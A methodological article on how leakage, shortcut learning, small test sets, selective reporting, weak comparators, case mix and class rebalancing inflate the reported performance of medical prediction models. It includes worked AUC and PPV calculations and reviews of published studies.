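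This happened often in 2020, when many teams built models to detect COVID-19 from chest images. Images of infected patients were scarce, so researchers often took them from one collection and the comparison images from another. One popular set of comparison images came from children aged one to five, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such merged data. The networks did well on test images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Methods for finding the influential parts of an image highlighted features such as the left–right markers that radiographers put beside the patient.

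Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 COVID-19 imaging papers in 2021 and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The Princeton University list includes 16 of the 62 papers as affected by leakage, such as duplicate images in both the training and test sets and unrepresentative test sets.

Developers now often start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of images, and adapt them to a task. These models have the same problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test by Kömen and colleagues of 20 such models for microscope slides, on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more by centre than by tissue or disease type. Errors increased as centre and diagnosis became more closely linked in the training data.

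However, a model that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. Zhang (2026) removed most of the hospital information from one foundation model's output, and the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579. The AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model had relied little on the hospital for that task. Removing hospital information also discards some useful information, since hospitals differ in how ill their patients are.

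Shortcuts can also come from the patient's body. Networks can estimate age from a chest X-ray, and an enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a model meant to detect enlarged hearts may partly be detecting age. *RoentMod* (2025) tests diagnostic models on altered copies of real X-rays, and the results suggest that current models may use one finding to predict another that often accompanies it.

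### Exam questions in the training text

Language models may have seen the test questions during training. Researchers often test them on questions from medical licensing exams and report the share they answer correctly. Many of those questions have been online for years with their answers, and developers train the models on text from the web. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that the altered questions still made sense, which left 68. All six models they tested lost accuracy, by between 9 and 38 percentage points, and the two built to reason step by step lost least. This shows that a high exam score can depend on the wording, but it doesn't prove that the models had memorised the questions, because ruling out every other option is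 harder than recognising a familiar one. Stronger models have since replaced all six, but their training text is more recent and so no less likely to include the questions.

### Signs for readers

The best-known warning sign of leakage is an AUC close to 1 on a problem that doctors find hard. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia*, reviewed 17 studies that predicted a drop in blood pressure after patients were put under general anesthesia. The average AUC was 0.81, but one study had an AUC of exactly 1.000, which Meng and colleagues call biologically implausible and attribute to leakage or chance.

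Leakage can also produce figures that look quite ordinary. One team reported an AUC of 0.85 for finding bone metastases that radiologists could not see on CT. The team had oversampled before splitting, and Demircioğlu estimates that the true figure could be 0.65 to 0.70. So it is worth checking the methods whatever the headline number:

- The paper gives the number of images but not the number of patients, or doesn't state that the split was by patient.
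- The test set contains more patients with the condition than the data set could have supplied. Some of them must be artificial.
- The most important predictors are treatments, late complications or codes.
- The paper never specifies the moment at which the model makes its prediction.
- Patients with and without the condition came from different hospitals or image collections.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal a leak. With 38 early births, a sensitivity calculated over all of them can be 97.4% or 100%, but not 99%. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops this idea into formal tests, which can reveal oversampling before cross-validation without rebuilding the model.

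Readers can't catch every error from the paper alone. In the civil war research, Kapoor and Narayanan could find the errors only by going through the code.

### Checks for authors

The most effective precaution is to split the data by patient before doing anything else. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends choosing predictors, rescaling, filling in missing values and resampling on the training data only, and keeping duplicates and altered copies of an image on the same side of the split.

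Authors can test the whole procedure for leaks by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and running every step again. The shuffled outcomes have no real relation to the patients' data, so the test AUC should be about 0.5, and a value well above that means a leak. Hornaday and colleagues did this with their corrected procedure. The neural network had an AUC of 0.80 on the development data, which shows how badly it overfitted, but 0.49 on the test folds. For scans with many slices, the shuffle has to give all of a patient's slices the same new outcome, or it will miss leaks from patients whose slices are in both the training and test sets.

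Shuffling cannot detect predictors that come after the outcome, because it breaks their link with the outcome as well. To avoid such predictors, Ramadan and colleagues advise fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data that the record system had stored by then. Other time labels can mislead. For example, coders assign the flag for conditions "present on admission" after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues also want papers to state briefly when each type of variable becomes available.

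Researchers can check for shortcuts by blacking out the lungs in every chest X-ray, retraining the model and seeing whether it still works. If the AUC stays high, the model is predicting the diagnosis from something outside the lungs. Testing on images from another hospital helps too, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss a shortcut that also works there.

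## How much can a small test set and a choice of results inflate the figure?

A published AUC can be too high even when the test patients were kept entirely separate from the development data. In a small test set, the AUC depends heavily on which patients happen to be included. These chance errors would roughly cancel out across the literature if researchers reported every result, but researchers choose what to report and tend to favor the higher figures.

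### The margin of error of an AUC

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 on 150 test patients, 30 of whom have the condition. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which is roughly how much an AUC from a test set of that size typically differs from the AUC the model would have on an unlimited number of similar patients.

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)}

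Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of patients with the condition and n₀ the number without. Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the condition both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the chance that one random patient with the condition scores higher than two random patients without it. The formula includes Q₁ and Q₂ because the pairs overlap. Each patient with the condition belongs to 120 of the 3,600 pairs, so one badly scored patient can put many pairs in the wrong order. With only the AUC, a reader can approximate Q₁ as A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

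For this model, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.13, 0.48 and 6.97, which sum to 7.58. Dividing by 3,600 gives 0.0021, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.046. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC, from 0.76 to 0.94. A test set of 150 patients is too small to show whether the model is fairly ordinary or remarkably good.

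Nearly all of the 7.58 comes from the last term, which shrinks only when the test set has more patients with the condition. Adding 30 patients with the condition would cut the standard error from 0.046 to 0.034, while adding 1,080 patients without it would cut the standard error only to 0.044. Researchers need about four times as many patients in both groups to halve the standard error.

Many published test sets are smaller than this one. *Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 116 papers from 2023 in radiomics, which builds models from measurements computed on medical scans. The median test set had 70 patients when drawn from the same source as the development data and 71 when drawn from elsewhere. If 28 of 70 patients had the condition, an AUC of 0.85 would have a confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.95. Only 11 of the 116 papers justified their sample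 size. *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, a review of models that combine pathology images with molecular data, found no study that presented a sample-size calculation.

Even a correctly calculated interval reflects only chance variation in the test set, because its calculation assumes a fixed model. Developing the model on different patients would have produced a somewhat different one. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose adding this uncertainty to the test-set uncertainty and reporting the share due to each. In their case study, uncertainty in the model made up between 12% and 78% of the total variance, depending on the performance measure.

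### How many test patients are enough?

An old rule of thumb is to have at least 100 test patients with the condition and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept this as a starting point but prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. Researchers state the prevalence and AUC they expect, decide how narrow the confidence interval should be, and calculate the number of patients needed.

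One example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, developed with data from 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. With an expected AUC of 0.77 and a prevalence of 43%, estimating the AUC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients. Checking whether the predicted risks are right requires 949. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* adds calculations for measures that depend on a threshold, which need fewer than 949 patients for this model.

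For a model with an AUC of 0.85, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a confidence interval 0.1 wide with about 485 patients if 20% have the condition, and with about 4,550 if 2% do. The number of patients with the condition is almost the same (97 and 91). An AUC from a test set of 4,000 patients may therefore be less certain than one from a test set of 500, so readers should look for the number who had the condition.

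Teams that use existing records can't choose the sample size, but Riley and colleagues point out that, before paying for the data, these teams can calculate how wide the confidence interval will be at that size.

### The best of ten

Suppose a team builds ten models by different methods, all with a true AUC of 0.85, and tests each on a separate set of 150 patients. Each result has a standard error of 0.046. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten results will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or 0.07, above the true value. By reporting the highest result, the team would typically claim an AUC of about 0.92 for a model no better than the other nine.

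Teams usually test all their models on the same patients, which makes the errors correlated. If several of the 30 patients with the condition happen to have a very mild form, most of the models will give them low scores and the AUCs will fall together. Picking the best model inflates its AUC only through the part of the error that differs between models, so the inflation is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the errors were independent, where r is the correlation between them.

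| Equally good models tested | Average inflation of the best, independent errors | Average inflation of the best, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. Ten versions of one neural network probably make more similar errors than a regression and a random forest do. Correlation doesn't remove the luck that comes from testing every model on the same patients. If the 150 patients happen to be easy to classify, all ten AUCs are too high, and picking the highest inflates the figure further.

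A team can inflate its figure without being dishonest if it compares ten methods on a set of test patients and reports the best method's result on those same patients. A similar problem arises when a team uses ordinary cross-validation both to tune a model and to measure its performance. The usual 95% interval doesn't help, because it is centred on the inflated figure.

*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and found that 49% compared at least two models. Of the 451 studies that reported an AUC, only 35 had one below 0.70.

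Ghimire and colleagues also looked for selection between studies by plotting each AUC against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, but the low side was nearly empty. That fits with teams leaving weak results unpublished, though they name other explanations, such as differences in how hard the tasks are. Another explanation is that they plotted AUCs on a logit scale, which stretches out values near 1 and gives a high AUC a larger standard error. With 30 patients who have the condition and 120 who don't, the standard error on that scale is 0.36 for an AUC of 0.85 and 0.59 for an AUC of 0.95. Some of the lopsidedness would therefore appear even if every team published all its results.

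### Labels and the pile-up above round numbers

Many papers describe their AUC with a word such as "good" or "excellent", taken from published scales that disagree with each other. An AUC of 0.65 is "acceptable" according to *Determinants of early lactation failure in mothers of moderately preterm neonates*, "poor" according to *Determining the quality of life-aged care consumer threshold*, and "satisfactory" according to *Identifying the Oxidative Stress-related Hub Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy by Bioinformatics Analysis*. An AUC of 0.85 is "excellent", "good" and "outstanding" on the same three scales, respectively.

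The scales do share their boundaries, which mostly fall at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, although nothing about patients changes at those values. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends AUC as a way to compare models but finds no good justification for using one "good enough" value for all data sets. The boundaries still give a researcher with an AUC of 0.79 a reason to want 0.80.

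In July 2022, researchers downloaded all of PubMed, a database of medical papers, to find out whether these boundaries affect what gets published. Their program searched more than 19 million abstracts and extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 of them. About 31% of the values were the ends of confidence intervals, which the researchers analysed separately. They left out values given to only one decimal place, which would have created false spikes, then sorted the remaining AUCs into bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts.

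If researchers reported everything, the histogram should be smooth, though nobody knows its exact shape. The real one had a large excess of AUCs just above 0.7, a shortfall below 0.8, a sharp jump just above 0.8 and another excess just above 0.9. The departures from the smooth curve amounted to thousands of AUCs. Keeping only the highest AUC in each abstract did not remove the pattern.

The program made some errors, such as mistaking a statement of what counts as a good AUC for a result. When the researchers checked 300 abstracts by hand, they found that it had correctly handled 98% of those that contained an AUC. They argue that the misreadings make the jumps look smaller than they are, because the misreadings add false values at exactly 0.70 and 0.80, which fall in the bins below the jumps.

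Journals might cause the pattern by rejecting papers with lower AUCs. To test this, the researchers looked separately at PLOS ONE, which welcomes negative findings and does not select papers for novelty or impact. Its histogram had a similar shape, with an excess of AUCs just above 0.8, which suggests that authors, rather than editors, cause the pattern.

This is good evidence that the boundaries influence authors, but it doesn't show how. One team may have rerun its analysis with other predictors or without some outliers until the AUC passed 0.80, while another with an AUC of 0.78 may never have written a paper. Both would leave the same gap, since PLOS ONE can publish only what authors submit. Authors may also have reported a lower AUC in the full text but left it out of the abstract. We also can't tell from a histogram which papers have inflated figures.

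The bump in reported AUCs just above round numbers is also a poor guide to the size of the inflation. Moving an AUC from 0.79 to 0.81 adds only 0.02. A team that reports the best of ten models, whatever its AUC, can inflate the figure by more than that without creating a bump, because it isn't aiming for a round number.

### Beating the previous best

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 covered classification, such as telling malignant from benign, and 221 covered segmentation, or outlining an organ or tumour. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this claim with a significance test. The median lead in accuracy was 0.01,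 and the median test set for classification had 500 images.

Christodoulou and colleagues then calculated the probability, given the published figures, that the second-ranked model was really at least as good as the winner. Suppose two models classify the same 500 images. Both are right on 400 and both are wrong on 45. The new model alone is right on 30 and the old one alone on 25, so their accuracies are 86% and 85%. The evidence that the new model is better comes only from the 55 images on which they differ, and 55 tosses of a fair coin often split at least as unevenly as 30 to 25.

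The Bayesian calculation starts from a neutral assumption about how often each model alone is right, then updates it with the 30 images that only the new model got right and the 25 that only the old model got right. It gives a probability of about 25% that the old model is at least as good. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 3%. This agrees with Christodoulou and colleagues' simulations, in which a lead of 0.01 in accuracy needed a test set at least eight times the median size.

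The probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25% respectively. It can never exceed 50%, since the winner did score higher. These percentages mean that most of the papers had too little evidence for the claim they made, not that 86% of the claims are false. In the example, the odds are still three to one in favour of the new model.

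The calculation depends on how often two models are right on the same images, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this overlap from 12 other imaging tasks, and their conclusions held when they assumed a higher or lower overlap. Only 43 of the classification papers gave enough information to be included. The method also accounts only for chance in the test set, so if a team chose the best version of its new model by looking at the test results, its claim is weaker than the calculated probability suggests.

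### Choosing what to compare with

A new model can also look better because the researchers compared it with a weak one. The problem is easiest to see in multimodal models, which combine sources of data such as a CT scan and blood tests. Their developers need to show that the extra source helps. Suppose a combined model has an AUC of 0.86, a model using only clinical records has 0.83 and a model using only the scan has 0.74. The combined model improves on the best single source by 0.03. If the developers compare it only with the scan model, they will report a gain of 0.12.

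Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 studies of such models in full text. An earlier systematic review supplied 81, and the other 96 came from a random sample of PubMed records from January 2025 to September 2026. For each study, Feng compared the main multimodal model with the strongest single-source model in the paper. A fixed rule identified the main model, so that Feng never chose it for its score. (An earlier review had taken the best-scoring one.)

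The median test set had 216.5 patients in the older group and 150 in the recent one. The multimodal model performed better in about 89% of studies. Among the 127 that reported both AUCs, the median gain was 0.042, a little less than the standard error of a single AUC in the 150-patient example. The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients where the image-only model had an AUC of 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected from chance.

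Feng found an average gain of 0.046 in studies that had built a separate model for every source and 0.080 in the others. After adjustment for test-set size, period and external validation, the difference was 0.030, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.056. The two groups could differ in other ways, so Feng also made the comparison within studies. For 78 studies that had a model for every source, Feng calculated what the gain would have been if the developers had never built the strongest single-source model. The average would have risen from 0.046 to 0.108, but leaving out the strongest source is the worst case. With a single comparator picked at random, the gain would have risen by 0.035, almost the same as the unadjusted difference of 0.034 between the two groups.

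The missing comparator is often an inexpensive model built on ordinary clinical data. In 27 of the 60 studies in this analysis that included such a model, it was the best single-source model or tied for best. A hospital relying on a paper without that comparison could pay for scans that add little to its existing records.

Gains also depend on how much room there is for improvement. The median gain was 0.127 when the comparator's AUC was 0.70 or lower and 0.023 when it was above 0.90. A gain is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the comparator's AUC beside it.

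Readers need a confidence interval or a statistical test for the difference between the two models to judge whether the gain was real, but only 46.9% of the older studies and an estimated 41.2% of the recent ones reported either. About 12% reported a gain with a measure of its uncertainty and confirmed it on patients from another place or setting. Yet 84.0% of the older papers and an estimated 87.7% of the recent ones claimed that the model could be clinically useful or would improve care.

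Feng did most of the coding alone, which is a limitation, although a second reviewer recoded 36 studies and agreed with Feng on 33 of 35 judgements about whether every source had its own model. Feng planned the within-study analysis only after the main one, but wrote down the method before extracting the figures. The result is also expected arithmetically, since removing the strongest comparator can't make a gain smaller.

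### What authors can do

The simplest improvement is to print a 95% confidence interval beside every AUC, along with the number of test patients who had the condition. A claim that one model beats another needs an interval for the difference in AUC. Separate intervals for the two models are a poor substitute because they ignore that both models were tested on the same patients.

*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains how to account for the correlation between two AUCs measured on the same patients. Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.81 and 0.85 on the same 150 patients. If the researchers treat the results as independent, the interval for the difference of 0.04 is −0.09 to 0.17. If they account for a correlation of 0.8, it narrows to −0.02 to 0.10, because chance variation that affects both AUCs cancels out when they subtract one from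 the other. The narrower interval still includes zero, so 150 patients are too few to show that the second model is better. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, with separate patients for each model, an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.900 requires 176 patients with the condition and 176 without it per model.

Authors also need strong baselines. For a multimodal model, that means a separate model for each data source, tested on the same patients. Feng notes that this adds little work for a team that already has the data. A regression on routine clinical information is a sensible baseline for almost any new model, since a hospital could usually have one without buying anything.

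If a team chooses among its ten candidates using only the development data, then runs the chosen model on the test set once, the choice doesn't inflate the AUC, because no model was picked for a lucky test result. A protocol written before anyone sees the test results makes this easier to verify, if it names the outcome, the test patients, the main measure and the rule for choosing the final model. The PubMed histogram paper also recommends registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. It acknowledges that few teams use them and that protocols don't entirely prevent later changes.

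A team that has already run several models on the test set should report all the results. If ten models have AUCs between 0.82 and 0.86 on 150 patients, a reader who sees all ten can tell that the methods are practically indistinguishable, but one who sees only the 0.86 may mistake it for a discovery.

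## What happens when the test patients are balanced or hand-picked?

A large, fully reported test set can still mislead if its patients differ from those the model will be used on. Researchers often test a model on equal numbers of patients with and without the condition, or choose patients whose diagnosis is beyond doubt. Balancing the two groups inflates the PPV, but a reader can correct for this with some arithmetic. Choosing clear-cut patients also inflates the sensitivity, specificity and AUC, and a reader can't correct for that by calculation.

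### PPV and prevalence

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition. The model flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 10% of the other 900, which is another 90 patients, so only half of the 180 flags are right. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who are true positives, and the denominator adds the share who are false positives. Here is the same model at three prevalences, again with 1,000 patients.

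| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | True positives | False positives | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 90% |

If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a paper that tests it on a balanced set can truthfully report 90% accuracy and 90% positive predictive value as well. On a ward where 2% of patients have the condition, staff using the same model would answer more than six alerts for each patient they found.

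### Converting a balanced result

Suppose a paper reports a PPV of 81% from a test set of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. The model flagged 170 of the first group and 40 of the second, so its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 80%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 0.0425 ÷ (0.0425 + 0.19), or 18%.

When a paper reports only the PPV, readers can get the same answer using odds. The model had 170 true positives and 40 false positives, so the odds that a flagged patient had the condition were 4.25 to 1. The test set had one patient without the condition for every patient with it, while the clinic has 19. Dividing 4.25 by 19 gives odds of 0.22 to 1 in the clinic, which is again a PPV of 18%.

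The conversion works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the clinic as in the test set. That is a reasonable assumption if the researchers started with everyone the clinic would see and then randomly discarded some patients without the condition. The remaining patients are a fair sample of each group, so the AUC is also unbiased, though less precise.

The reader also needs to know the clinic's prevalence, and often can't get it from the study. In a case-control study, researchers pick patients with and without the condition separately, usually from a source population of unknown size. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* recommends drawing both groups from a defined cohort instead, so that researchers know how many patients each control represents.

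### Clear cases and healthy controls

Case mix is how ill, how varied and how easy to tell apart the patients in a group are. Suppose that, among the ten patients on the invented ward, patient B, who counts as not having deteriorated, needed extra oxygen for an hour, and patient G's deterioration was mild. If the researchers drop both as borderline, three patients who deteriorated and five who did not remain, and the model ranks all 15 pairs correctly. The AUC rises from 0.79 to 1. At the 20% threshold, the sensitivity rises from 75% to 100% and the specificity from 67% to 80%. The prevalence only falls from 40% to 38%, so converting for prevalence would change almost nothing.

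*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why this happens with real diseases, many of which lie on a continuum. Diabetes, for example, can be defined by a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more, and a slightly inaccurate test will mostly misclassify people close to 7.0. A study that compares hospital patients with healthy volunteers has few people near the cut-off, so the test misclassifies fewer of them. In the paper's simulations, with a prevalence of 20%, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when glucose-like values followed a single bell curve, and 98% and 99% when the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

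They also give a hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The PPV was 96% in that study, or 78% when converted to the 10% prevalence the doctor expects. But a second study tested ordinary people, 10% of whom were infected, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, giving a PPV of 50%. Correcting for prevalence therefore removed less than half of the exaggeration in the PPV.

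A test's performance can differ between groups even when nobody has hand-picked the patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study in which a positive exercise test multiplied the odds of coronary artery disease by 17 in patients with normal or slightly raised blood pressure, but by 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, the PPV would be 65% in the first group and 30% in the second.

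### How large is the bias?

Researchers have estimated the effect by comparing studies of the same test that used different designs. They usually measure performance with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among patients with the condition divided by the odds of a positive result among patients without it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9), or 81.

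| Analysis | Studies | Comparison | How much larger the diagnostic odds ratio was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lijmer and colleagues | 184 | Case-control designs against cohorts | About 3 times |
| Rutjes and colleagues | 487 | Severe cases and healthy controls against cohorts | 4.9 times (0.6 to 37.3) |
| Rutjes and colleagues | 487 | Other case-control designs against cohorts | 1.1 times (0.4 to 3.4) |
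| Ban and colleagues | 287 | Case-control designs against cohorts or unclear designs | 2.2 times (1.2 to 4.3) |

The first estimate comes secondhand from *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. The highest, 4.9, from Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), is based on only five studies of two tests. The exaggeration was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol, so 4.9 is a very rough guide. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* (Ban, Emparanza and colleagues, 2016) provides the most relevant estimate because it covers prediction rules rather than single tests.

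An odds ratio 2.2 times too large can correspond to a fairly small error in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a case-control study reports 90% for both, which gives a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. Dividing that by 2.2 gives 37, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 86%. At a prevalence of 2%, the PPV would then be 11% instead of 15.5%.

Selection can also make a model look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was about half as large in studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test. They suggest that doctors may skip the test when a patient almost certainly has or doesn't have the condition, which leaves the hard cases.

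Evidence on image-reading models is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' data sets may contain too much obvious disease. But *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* grouped 12 studies of models for a hip disease by type of control and found nearly the same AUC with healthy controls (0.96) as with controls who had other diseases (0.97). With so few studies, differences in the models or images could easily hide an effect of the controls. In both groups, more than half of the patients had the hip disease, a much higher share than in a normal clinic.

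### One sepsis model, several AUCs

Case mix can also make an AUC hard to interpret in a study that tests nearly everyone. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The group had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient visits and stays from 2023. Between March and August 2024, the model scored adult patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores.

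The test covered 198,494 encounters, 2.9% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among the 43,247 patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department.

The difference comes largely from patients who went home. Emergency visits that ended in discharge made up 68% of all encounters, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. AUC is calculated over pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. Using the study's counts, about 52% of these pairs match a sepsis patient admitted through the emergency department with a patient sent home from it, and only 15% match two patients admitted through it. Most of the pairs are therefore fairly easy to rank.

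Dutta and colleagues give the same explanation for a decline in AUC between hospital settings. For sepsis within eight hours of a prediction, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, so the patients are harder to tell apart.

The relevant AUC depends on how the model will be used. An alert that runs from arrival has to cover every patient, since nobody yet knows who will be admitted. But if emergency doctors can already tell that most of the patients they send home are well, much of the 0.89 reflects a distinction they could make without a model. For a hospital that wants help with admitted patients, 0.75 is more relevant.

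The study also shows how a prevalence conversion can fail. At a score threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of all encounters, with a sensitivity of 82.4%, a false-positive rate of 19.3% and a PPV of 11.4%. Converting that result to the 10% prevalence among patients admitted through the emergency department gives a PPV of 32%. The observed PPV in those patients was 19.5%, even at a stricter threshold of 18, which should raise the PPV. The conversion overestimates the PPV because admitted patients without sepsis are sicker than the average visitor and cause more false alarms.

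### The definition of the outcome

Doctors have no single agreed test for sepsis, and Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Transforming sepsis management* that the choice of definition strongly affects a model's reported performance. Dutta and colleagues measured that effect by applying three definitions to the same model scores. They trained the model on Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research. The other two were SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which is used for public health surveillance.

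| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC, all encounters | AUC, admitted through the emergency department | PPV, all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 5.9% |

A paper could therefore report an AUC of 0.94 or 0.69 for the same model. The SEP-1 definition gave the highest AUC but not the highest PPV, partly because SEP-1 sepsis was the rarest. A likely reason for the high AUC is that SEP-1 requires signs such as a fast heart rate or fever along with organ dysfunction, and the model uses vital signs and laboratory results as inputs.

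The definition of sepsis also determines when it starts, and so how much warning a model gives. The median warning was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. Dutta and colleagues checked whether the model's predictions merely reflected doctors' suspicions. Counting only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not reduce the AUC for Sepsis-3. Counting only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis, reduced it to 0.75. That drop is hard to interpret because the restriction probably also changed the mix of patients.

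### Rebalancing the training data

Developers also change the balance of patients when they build a model. The usual argument for this, according to *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (2026), is that standard algorithms favour the larger group when an outcome is rare. Developers can discard patients without the condition (undersampling), duplicate patients who have it (random oversampling), create artificial cases with SMOTE, or give patients with the condition more weight. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed models for surgery and found that the rarer outcome affected fewer than 20% of patients in about 72% of studies. More than half of those studies made no correction, and most of the others resampled the data, usually by oversampling.

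Rebalancing makes the predicted risks too high. If 2% of patients have a condition, there are 49 patients without it for each one with it. A model built on equal numbers of each learns odds about 49 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 49 to 9, so the model predicts a risk of 84%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. They built logistic regressions with and without resampling, and the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 either way. After resampling, the odds of cancer were too high by a factor of roughly four, so a woman with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 50%. If surgeons had used a threshold of 30% or more, the net benefit would have been negative, which is worse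 than treating nobody.

Without resampling, the model found only 31% of the cancers at the default threshold of 50%. Results like this lead developers to resample. But lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, gave about the same balance of sensitivity and specificity as resampling did, and the predicted risks stayed accurate.

That study covered only regression. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to several kinds of machine learning and ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients, with tasks that included finding undiagnosed diabetes and predicting death from sepsis. Compared with models built on the original data, the AUC changed by −0.002 with random oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE, and all three made the predicted risks less accurate. In *Interpretable machine learning for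 chronic kidney disease prediction*, where 11.4% of patients had the disease, SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed risk in a logistic regression from about 2 percentage points to 18.

### The case for rebalancing

Defenders of rebalancing argue that it can improve the ranking of patients and that developers can correct the predicted risks afterwards. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested two tree-based methods on five public data sets. SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867 and the calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.061. Undersampling did far more damage. In one data set with 34 positive cases, it left about 50 records to learn from, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395.

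Liu then recalibrated the SMOTE models by fitting a curve from their scores to the outcomes in held-out data. The calibration error fell to 0.021, well below the error without SMOTE, but the AUC fell to 0.848. The improvement in ranking disappeared, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data. Only one of the five data sets is medical, so the larger study by Andersen and colleagues is better evidence for hospitals.

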